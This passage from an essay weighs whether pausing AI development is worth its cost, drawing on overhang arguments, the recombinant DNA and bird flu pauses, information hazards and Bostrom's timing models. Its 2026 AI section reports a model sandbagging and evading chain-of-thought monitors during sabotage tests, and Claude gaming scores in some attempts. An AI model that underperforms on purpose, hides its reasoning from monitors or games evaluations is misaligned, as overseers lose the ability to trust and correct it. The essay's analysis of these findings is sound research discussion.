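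Matthew Barnett, also writing in 2023, thought societies would see the jump coming and hesitate to resume. The longer a halt lasts, the bigger the expected jump, so politicians may keep extending the halt or end it very slowly. In Germany, a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a plan to close every reactor. Barnett gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

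Barnett's prediction partly answers Belrose's worry, since a society that resumes slowly or never doesn't get a sudden jump. But the halt would get harder to enforce as computing became cheaper. Barnett estimated that even if an international ban raised the cost of producing hardware about tenfold, ordinary progress might bring it back down within a decade. The worst outcome might be a long halt that one country or company breaks in secret, because it would have the whole backlog to itself while everyone else obeyed the rules.

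A limit could cause a different problem if everyone obeys it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, suggested that many companies might catch up with one another just below the limit, then race harder once it was lifted than they would if one company had a comfortable lead. Ord accepted that this could happen. In the example, the computing for a run at the limit would cost just over a third as much after three years, so more companies could afford it.

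### Making the jump smaller

A halt would probably slow hardware progress too. Belrose expected governments to leave chip research alone because chips have many other uses, but AI buyers have become much more important to chipmakers since she wrote. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If those buyers left, chipmakers would have much less money to design the next generation of chips and build factories.

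They wouldn't all leave, though, because companies also need chips to run the models they already have. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Some of the fall comes from new, more efficient models, which a strict halt might prevent. The rest would let people use existing models far more heavily, for instance by having them attempt a problem many times and compare the results. That would sustain demand for chips, but it would also give society some gradual experience of stronger AI.

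Governments could also raise the limit in stages. In the example, the backlog is 74-fold when the halt ends, and chips and algorithms add another 4.2-fold each year while the limit is rising. To clear the backlog in three years, regulators would have to let effective computing grow about 18-fold a year, slightly faster than before the halt. Over six years, the rate would be less than ninefold a year, much slower than before the halt. This assumes that budgets stay the same and that regulators can measure improvements in algorithms.

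Belrose doubted that any government would stick to a careful schedule once the subject became a political fight. Ord mentioned a permanent limit on how much capabilities may increase each year, which would remove the need to choose a restart date, but he said he didn't know where to set it.

The expected end date of a halt affects how much money is kept ready for the restart. Ord prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause suggests that work restarts automatically, and he wants someone to have to make the case for lifting the ban. He thinks a moratorium probably gets easier to maintain as it becomes normal and investors write off their losses, although he admits that pressure to end it could build instead. If he is right about investors, an open-ended halt leaves less money ready for the restart than one with a published end date. A short, fixed pause gives companies good reason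 to keep their staff and save their budgets, so it may be the kind most likely to end in full catch-up.

Rules can cover hardware directly. When Wiblin raised the growing supply of chips, Ord pointed to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. If ASML stopped making them, yearly chip production might stop growing. This would slow the build-up of chips but not end it, because existing factories would keep producing them. Ord also imagined the United States and China each bringing a million chips to Geneva and destroying them. He meant this as a check that both sides were keeping an agreement, but it would also reduce the overhang. Clark reports in *Import AI 421* that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have surveyed other technical tools for slowing or stopping AI.

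Algorithms are much harder to control, because people can develop them in small experiments and publish them online. Barnett thought stopping this would take worldwide monitoring and a police force to suppress what people normally consider free speech. If the biggest gains appear only in large models, limits on large experiments would stop researchers from confirming some of those gains, but they could still publish the ideas.

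### The search for past examples

If halting a technology commonly causes overhang, history should contain examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for them and concluded in his summary that there were none.

He examined several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies, mostly with records of cost and production, and from 21 case studies of technological progress. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When a graph had that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the catch-up. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

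The land speed record came closest to catching up with its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't properly resume until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. Records then rose quickly for two years but stalled again just short of that trend. The sport had little funding, so people working on a more important technology might have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner.

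Other cases failed one of his tests:

- **Optical cables and particle accelerators.** Both had pauses followed by rapid growth, but the pauses came from the limits of existing designs.
- **Alcohol.** The United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. Heninger found no usable data on production costs, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it. That is weak evidence, because the ban ended during the Great Depression.
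- **Nuclear power.** Its supporters hope that lighter regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper. Extending the trend of the 1960s to the present would make them about a million times cheaper, which nobody expects. But Heninger drew that trend from only four years of data.

Readers of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggested more cases in the comments, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships until 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in those years, and the United States then built carriers very quickly. Heninger found signs of overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the other great powers' navies. He also concluded that the tonnage figures were too unreliable to use. The Second World War is enough to explain why America built so many ships.

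Another commenter argued that AI's history has examples, because researchers have often broken records soon after getting better hardware. In 2012 a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years while gamers' spending funded better chips. This shows that unused hardware can make progress abrupt, but not what happens after a ban, since nobody had banned the research.

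Heninger gave several reasons why overhang might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, strict guidelines replaced the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research. Bans also drive away investors and, more slowly, talent, and they reduce demand for the input that is supposed to accumulate. He concluded that overhang after an AI pause is plausible but shouldn't be expected by default.

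That conclusion is reasonable, but his failure to find a clear case is only modest evidence for it. Very few of the hundreds of graphs show an important technology that an outside force stopped and then fully released while its main input kept improving. If overhang followed half of all such halts, a search that found only three halts would still have a one in eight chance of finding no overhang. The land speed record also seems to partly support the overhang theory.

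Pig-organ transplants, which Heninger didn't discuss, fit the pattern better than most of his cases, because other fields funded the development of CRISPR during the long lull in transplants. But the lull was partly due to technical problems, some of the tools developed during it made transplants safer, and surgeons could still operate on one patient at a time when they resumed.

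## Does early and open research improve safety?

Belrose complains that a halt would leave safety researchers studying old AI models. This is an example of premise 4, the claim that stopping research gives up safety knowledge and warning time. Defenders of the delay argument usually recommend work that is both early and open, but research can also be early and secret, like the Manhattan Project, or late and openly reported, like the pig-kidney transplants of 2025.

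Early research gives people a real system to study. It may also let small failures happen before large ones, as with the computer viruses that Kurzweil cited, and it gives lawmakers time to write rules before an industry exists to oppose them. But it can also bring the danger closer. Suppose that without early research, a dangerous technology would arrive in 2050 and a good defence in 2055. If the research brings the defence forward by ten years and the technology by five, both arrive in 2045 and the unprotected period disappears. If it brings the technology forward by ten years and the defence by five, the unprotected period doubles to ten years. So research that teaches people something about safety improves it only if it also advances the defence more than the dangerous technology.

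### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found an easy way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to work with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources.

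In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976.

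The pause led to the rules, which gave biologists a reason to breed the feeble bacteria, but it produced almost no laboratory evidence about the risk. Most of that evidence came later, from experiments done under the rules. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which usually died out within days. NIH scientists then tested something close to a worst case. In a high-security laboratory, they put the DNA of a virus that readily infects mice into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. They published the results in 1979. NIH began to relax the rules that year and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

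This is good evidence for part of premise 4, because nobody could have learned how these bacteria behave without making some. But the useful experiments were those designed to measure the danger, and a halt of several months did not prevent them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the alarm had been baseless, but he could say so with confidence only because other people had run the tests.

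The guidelines have lasted, with revisions, for fifty years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards. The current rules apply to institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, while the draft would also cover natural germs that cause human disease, according to NIH's comparison of the two (2026). The scientists at Asilomar worried about a new technique, but whether an experiment uses that technique turned out to be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

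### Stich on free inquiry and total bans

In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) rejected the most extreme positions on both sides. He argued that the right to free inquiry must have limits, because an absolute right would allow a scientist to give preschool children huge doses of plutonium to see what happened. Stich noticed that critics of the research brought up the argument for an absolute right more often than defenders did, apparently because it was easy to refute.

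The extreme argument for a ban was that even a low-risk experiment might produce a germ that destroyed humanity, and that no benefit could justify that risk. Stich called this sophistry. He argued that almost any experiment in chemistry or plant breeding has some tiny chance of ending in catastrophe, and so does stopping research, since people might someday need to alter crops quickly to prevent a famine. He compared the argument to Pascal's case for believing in God to avoid hell, which fails because there might instead be a jealous god who damns only Christians.

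Stich preferred to estimate the risk. For an epidemic to start, scientists would have to make a dangerous bacterium, and it would have to escape, survive in nature and outcompete microbes already living there. The chance of an epidemic is the product of these four chances. Experiments can measure the chances of escape and survival fairly well, and the risk can't be higher than the product of those two. If each is one in a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million. That limit applies to a single experiment, and ten thousand similar experiments would raise it to about one in a hundred. Stich also acknowledged that the method can't cover harms nobody has thought of.

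He found another problem that directly affects premise 4. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to do good, but telling the two apart requires knowing what would normally have happened. If research would normally continue, a ban harms the patients whom the research would have saved. If there would normally be no research, a ban harms nobody, and the research harms anyone it makes ill. Saying that a ban "forfeits" safety knowledge assumes that research would normally continue.

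Some opponents were less afraid of accidents than of a future tyrant who might use genetic engineering to design people. Stich replied that nobody can tell which research would lead to that. Research on restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular places, made recombinant DNA possible, even though other scientists had considered the field a backwater. He also thought it odd to believe that institutions are too weak to prevent monstrous uses of knowledge but strong enough to stop people from discovering it.

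This last reply is hasty, because a few dozen laboratories may be much easier to restrain before a discovery than millions of users afterwards. The 1974 pause worked partly because so few people could do the experiments. But Stich's point also counts against premise 1. He denied that societies do whatever technology allows, noting that nobody breeds humans the way farmers breed cows, although the methods would work. He was mostly right, though American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws.

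### Making bird flu more contagious

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the disputed kind makes a germ more contagious or more harmful. By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

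In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave the details out of two papers. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their research, which they extended to about a year. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published by the end of June.

The experiments showed that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, which some virologists had doubted. They also identified genetic changes to watch for, and scientists looked for such changes when the virus was found in American dairy cows in 2024. But the virus had probably been spreading among cows for months before anyone tested them, so testing sick cows sooner would have given more warning than a better list of mutations. The virus might also become contagious through genetic changes that neither team found.

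The 2012 pause gave governments time to agree on safety conditions for the work, and American officials used it to write criteria for funding such studies. The pause produced no new data about the virus.

The next pause taught people more. In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents, including one in which dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on the flu, SARS and MERS viruses. About twenty projects halted, though several soon received exemptions. During the pause, which lasted until December 2017, the government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the risks and benefits of this research. The firm found so little data on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories that it had to use figures from other industries. More virus experiments would not have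 provided that data. The government could have ordered the same analysis without a pause, but it hadn't done so before this one.

American policy became much stricter in 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH and other agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. The full policy, released in July 2026, bars federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, if the results could seriously harm society (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*). It covers any biological agent, while the old rules relied mostly on lists. Borderline projects can still get funding after an outside review.

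In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the US government's new policy on gain-of-function research and reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Others are unhappy with its wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told reporters that it could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists warn that the policy may leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

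The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) could sacrifice useful knowledge if agencies apply it broadly. Tuberculosis, for example, spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so halting those studies probably sacrifices useful knowledge for little extra safety. A narrow ban on making new pandemic viruses would sacrifice much less, because scientists could still collect wild viruses, develop vaccines and study weakened strains. The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and nobody can tell how broad it will be until agencies publish their guidance. Under the policy, some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but the ban itself applies only to federal money, and limits on privately funded work would need a new law.

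### When publication helps defenders

Fouchier's and Kawaoka's critics objected to publication as well as to the experiments. Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. That information may be a detailed recipe, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or just an idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. Journals can withhold a recipe much more easily than an idea. By the time the advisory board asked for cuts to the papers, flu laboratories around the world already knew that somebody had made H5N1 spread between ferrets.

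*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. The benefit to defenders depends on whether the knowledge is new to them, how many people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to put in place.

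Publishing research on software flaws tends to improve safety. Attackers often find the same flaws on their own, programmers can usually fix them within weeks, and automatic updates can send the fixes to millions of computers. Publishing flaws in locks is riskier because they are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which would have meant replacing the locks by hand. Publishing nuclear engineering research is riskier still, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build defenses such as bomb shelters.

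Shevlane and Dafoe thought the weaknesses exploited with AI research are often more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because they are hard to fix. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which a software update can't change. Detection programs may help, but attackers who have a copy of a detector can train their own systems to get past it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, which might still justify publication.

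They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a profession writing its rules, but if one team's competitors are certain to publish, following it may lose the team credit without protecting anybody, as the French physicists feared in 1939.

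Researchers usually have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) separated what a team releases, when, and to whom. A team might announce a result at once, share the working system only with people building defences, and publish the code a year later. They traced much of the disagreement over openness to different beliefs about facts. People who expect others to copy a system within weeks see little point in holding it back, while those who expect far more dangerous systems soon may want to practise restraint on a fairly harmless one. Secrecy also risks leaving a few rich companies and countries in control of the technology. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing risks before a project starts, as ethics committees do in medicine, which might leave fewer dangerous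 results to hide. They admitted that this is hard in AI, where a general method can have thousands of uses.

Premise 4 is therefore stronger for early research than for open research. A laboratory can learn how to contain a germ without publishing how to make it. But complete secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking whether the laboratory is as careful as it claims.

### Two findings from AI in 2026

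AI companies often say they need to build advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. Two reports from late summer 2026 offer conflicting evidence on this claim.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested whether AI can do some of the safety research itself. Two of them work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had standard tests, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small AI model, tried them and shared the results. Each trial used about half an hour of training on one chip, and a run could last up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results, and one test was kept hidden from the copies of Claude.

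The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, both on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the humans tackled, but the comparison favours Claude because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

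The result most relevant to premise 4 came from a smaller trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. This closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's full safety training. If weaker models can help make stronger ones safe, then building AI in stages provides help with safety that a halt would have delayed. The models of 2023 could not have run a research project like this.

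But the study covered faults that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous behaviour may be too new or too rare for any test to exist, and that safety could improve more slowly than capability because developers get quicker feedback on capability. If so, the date of the danger discussed at the start of this section might move forward faster than the date of the defence. Existing tests can also miss faults. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned of the misbehaviour behind its models' cybersecurity incidents earlier in the year.

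Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why this could get worse even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything. Somebody eventually has to judge whether a large set of test results means a new system is safe, and no test can check that judgement. Training rewards AI for work that looks correct to people, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred agreeing studies might be worth little more than one. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but a company might release a dangerous system before anybody runs them.

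The other report, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), was published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers, often with the help of another AI, check it for signs of deception or planned sabotage. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose without being caught, it succeeded, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

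OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade monitoring, but the finding still weakens the case for learning by building. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". A year later, the company's own product had made it less reliable. Chen and colleagues relied on the same technique. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which Claude re-ran an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. Anthropic is fairly confident of that count because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning, but it doesn't assume that this will be true of later models. The next generation of systems may therefore make safety knowledge from earlier ones out of date.

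Openness had mixed effects here too. Because OpenAI published its results, outsiders could object before the practice spread. But rivals also learned from press reports that Astra uses a more efficient design called a looped transformer. This design runs information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

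### Changing the order of discoveries

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, is a middle course between a general halt and full speed. It means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. Drexler had similarly argued for delaying molecular assemblers until defences were ready. The idea fits premise 1, because even if every technology eventually arrives, it matters a great deal whether protective ones, such as vaccines, arrive before the dangers they guard against.

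Some protective technologies make the dangerous technology safer, as the feeble bacteria did for recombinant DNA. Others, such as vaccines, better ventilation and tests that spot an outbreak early, defend against it. Still others replace it, so fewer people want the dangerous version. For bird flu, prioritising protective technologies would mean funding cow testing and broad vaccines before making the virus more contagious. For AI, it would mean favouring research on keeping a model's reasoning readable over designs that make it harder to read.

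One advantage of this strategy is that a government can pay for a defence against a dangerous technology without anyone's agreement, even if it can't stop its rivals from building the technology. Slowing the technology's development still requires cooperation, as a ban does.

The main difficulty is telling protective research from dangerous research in advance. Nobody would have put restriction enzymes on a list of risky topics in 1965. In AI, researchers interested in safety helped develop ways to train models on human feedback so that the models would do what people wanted. These methods also turned unreliable text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people use, and the money that followed paid for much bigger models. Automated safety research may also speed up AI development, since an AI that can run experiments on deception can probably run experiments on making AI more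 powerful.

The strategy is still useful because many cases are clear. Improving the air filters in schools, for example, doesn't make a pandemic more likely. When a project is both protective and dangerous, its supporters should have to explain why a safer project couldn't provide most of the same protection. Fouchier and Kawaoka would have had some trouble doing this, much more than the NIH scientists who fed bacteria to mice.

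### Gardiner on "arming the future"

The debate over solar geoengineering includes a moral version of premise 4. Its supporters say that governments will probably fail to cut emissions enough, so people later this century may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and spraying particles into the stratosphere, which would be bad but less bad. They conclude that scientists should start the research now so that those people will know how to do it. In a 2010 essay, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner called this argument "arming the future" and said he thought it left out most of what matters.

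Gardiner objected that the present generation is creating the emergency, not merely foreseeing a natural disaster. The people who offer to arm their descendants with research belong to that generation and could still reduce the danger. A father who is gambling away his children's savings might buy them a good book on how to live in poverty. The book could be useful, but he owes them much more than that, and he shouldn't talk as if he had no control over his gambling. Gardiner suspected that research appeals to rich countries partly because it is cheap and lets them feel they have done something.

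Gardiner also doubted that geoengineering research is the obvious way to prepare. If a catastrophe is likely, later generations might be better off with a fund to compensate the victims, or with plans to resettle people who lose their homes. Supporters of the research seldom call for these as urgently. The politics that prevented countries from cutting emissions could also prevent them from using geoengineering fairly. Finally, he argued that choosing the lesser evil can still leave a terrible stain on those who choose it, so putting people in that position is a serious wrong even if one also gives them the tools.

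Some of this is unfair to the scientists. The researchers behind SCoPEx didn't set any country's energy policy, and a climate scientist can study particles while campaigning for lower emissions. There is also little evidence so far that the research makes ordinary people complacent. In a German experiment published in 2016, people who had learned about spraying particles spent more on offsetting emissions than people who hadn't. Governments and oil companies may react differently. If the emergency does come, the people living through it will probably wish somebody had done the research, whoever was to blame.

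Gardiner's objection is stronger when the people predicting a bad future are the ones bringing it about. An AI company that says it must build a dangerous system now, because competition will soon make everyone careless, is part of that competition. Its prediction may be accurate and its safety research useful. But before it uses the prediction to justify going ahead, it should have to show that it has tried to prevent the carelessness it predicts.

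## Calculating when delay is worth its cost

Waiting can make a dangerous technology safer, but other dangers continue in the meantime, including some that the technology might have removed. The right time to go ahead depends on how fast each of these risks changes. Combining the four premises in a small model can show how much each matters.

### Step risk and state risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished step risks, which people incur once, when they first develop or introduce a technology, from state risks, which they bear for as long as the world stays in some condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. A step risk doesn't build up in this way, so there is no general reason to hurry the step or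 to postpone it, and postponing it helps only if the step gets safer.

A technology can be dangerous to introduce but then protect people from other dangers. Advanced AI might be like this, if it could help to stop pandemics and wars. The state risks are a reason to introduce it soon, and the step risk is a reason to wait until researchers know how to do it safely. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from a reading group on Bostrom's book, he thought in 2014 that the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with the step risk from AI, and he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

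### A rule for waiting

The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a successful launch of some technology would end every other risk of catastrophe, and that all that counts is surviving to a successful launch. Let m be the yearly risk of catastrophe while people wait. Let p be the chance that the launch itself causes a catastrophe, and let k be the rate at which p falls each year. If p starts at p₀, the chance of surviving t years and then launching successfully is

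e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))

Another year of waiting gains roughly k × p, which is the fall in the launch risk. It loses roughly m × (1 − p), the chance that a catastrophe strikes first and prevents a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger, which is until p falls to

m / (m + k)

With m at 1 percent and k at 10 percent, that is about 9 percent. If p starts at 30 percent, it takes about 12 years to fall that far. The overall chance of success is 70 percent for an immediate launch and 81 percent after a 12-year delay. After 30 years it drops back to 73 percent, because nearly all the danger by then comes from waiting.

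In this model, a "less ethical era" means k is zero or negative, so p stays the same or rises. Launching at once is then better than waiting. If p rises by 2 percent a year from 30 percent, a 12-year wait cuts the chance of success from 70 percent to about 55 percent.

Defenders of the delay argument don't need a claim as strong as premise 3. With p at 30 percent and m at 1 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if p falls by more than about 2.3 percent a year. If p is 5 percent, it must fall by more than 19 percent a year. So launching immediately can be right even while conditions are slowly improving, especially if the technology is already fairly safe.

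If premise 2 is right, p would jump when less careful people take over, and a large overhang could cause a similar jump. In the first example, the 12-year wait would do worse than an immediate launch only if the later developers were more than about 2.3 times as dangerous as the original ones would have been at the same date. Premise 4 is about k, which could fall close to zero if a halt also stopped safety research, and then there would be little point in waiting.

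Nobody knows the true value of k for AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If p fell that fast, the best wait in the example would be a little over three years instead of 12. The model also assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, so that half would continue even if developers spent nothing extra.

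The value of m is easy to overstate, because it should include only dangers that the launch would remove. Making bird flu more contagious or cloning a child would not protect anyone from nuclear war, for example. For research like this, m is close to zero, so under the rule we should wait as long as p keeps falling. Waiting may still deprive people of medicines or other benefits.

### If nobody has to launch

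The rule never recommends giving up the technology permanently. With a constant m, everyone who keeps waiting eventually suffers a catastrophe, and the rule doesn't count the years they live before it. If those years have value, giving up the technology permanently can be the best choice.

If m is 1 percent, a world that never launches lasts 100 years on average. Suppose a successful launch is worth 120 years of similar life and p is 30 percent. Launching at once is then worth 70 percent of 120, or 84 years, which is less than 100. Launching would be better than abstaining only if a success were worth more than 143 years.

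If conditions worsen, with p rising by 2 percent a year, and somebody launches in 20 years, the expected value falls to about 72 years. Launching now is better than launching later, as the delay argument claims, but never launching is better than both. The argument therefore supports launching now only if premise 1 rules out never launching.

Even if premise 1 is true, a delay may help. If p stayed at 30 percent, launching after 20 years would be worth about 87 years, slightly more than launching immediately, because people would have had 20 years of the better option unless a catastrophe happened in that time.

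### Bostrom's case for a short pause

If a successful launch is valuable enough, abstaining loses even at a very high risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached this result by considering only people who are alive today. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then lengthens the average life if

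(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97 percent is acceptable. Some writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom preferred to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day already.

The 97 percent figure depends mostly on the cure for ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. Wealth alone might justify much less risk. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, summarises a model by the economist Chad Jones in which even infinite wealth might not be worth a risk of extinction. Jones made an exception for AI that helps people live longer.

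Bostrom then asked how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. His m is the ordinary death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. On his assumptions, waiting pays until p falls to (m − m₁)/(m + k), where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. This is almost the same as the simple rule. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent. These are some of the best waiting times he calculated:

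| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

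The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls enough to proceed, and when safety research has no effect, because waiting doesn't make the work safer. A long delay makes sense only if the risk is high and falling slowly.

Bostrom also changed the values in the model. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if each future year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, then falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good. If people value each extra year of life less the more they already have, it rises again to 8.4 years, and the launch would still carry a 21 percent chance of killing everybody.

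Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and then pausing once somebody can build it. The advice comes from a more detailed version of his model, which treats the years before AGI separately from the pause. He expected safety research to speed up sharply during the pause, because researchers could examine the real system and get its help. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about the first four months of the pause, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

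In the model, reaching the pause sooner is also often better. In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until then. If developers could skip those ten years, they would do best to skip them and launch after a pause of 1.3 years.

Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea, and this advice depends on the early burst of progress. Real systems will give researchers something to study, but if advanced systems are also harder to examine, as OpenAI found with Astra's reasoning, the burst could be much smaller than he assumed.

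Developers could run tests during the pause and launch once the results are good, rather than on a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing doubled the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduced the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, testing cut the wait by two years and slightly raised the risk. He added that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

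### How a pause could backfire

The calculation treats the launch date as something a single decision-maker can choose. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody has such control and listed ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- **Bad timing.** A pause comes too early, seems pointless, and leaves people unwilling to pause when it would help. Or people ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and nobody believes the next warning.
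- **Displacement.** Work goes underground, to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or into military programmes that are exempt from the rules.
- **Bad rules.** Companies spend their effort on paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers.
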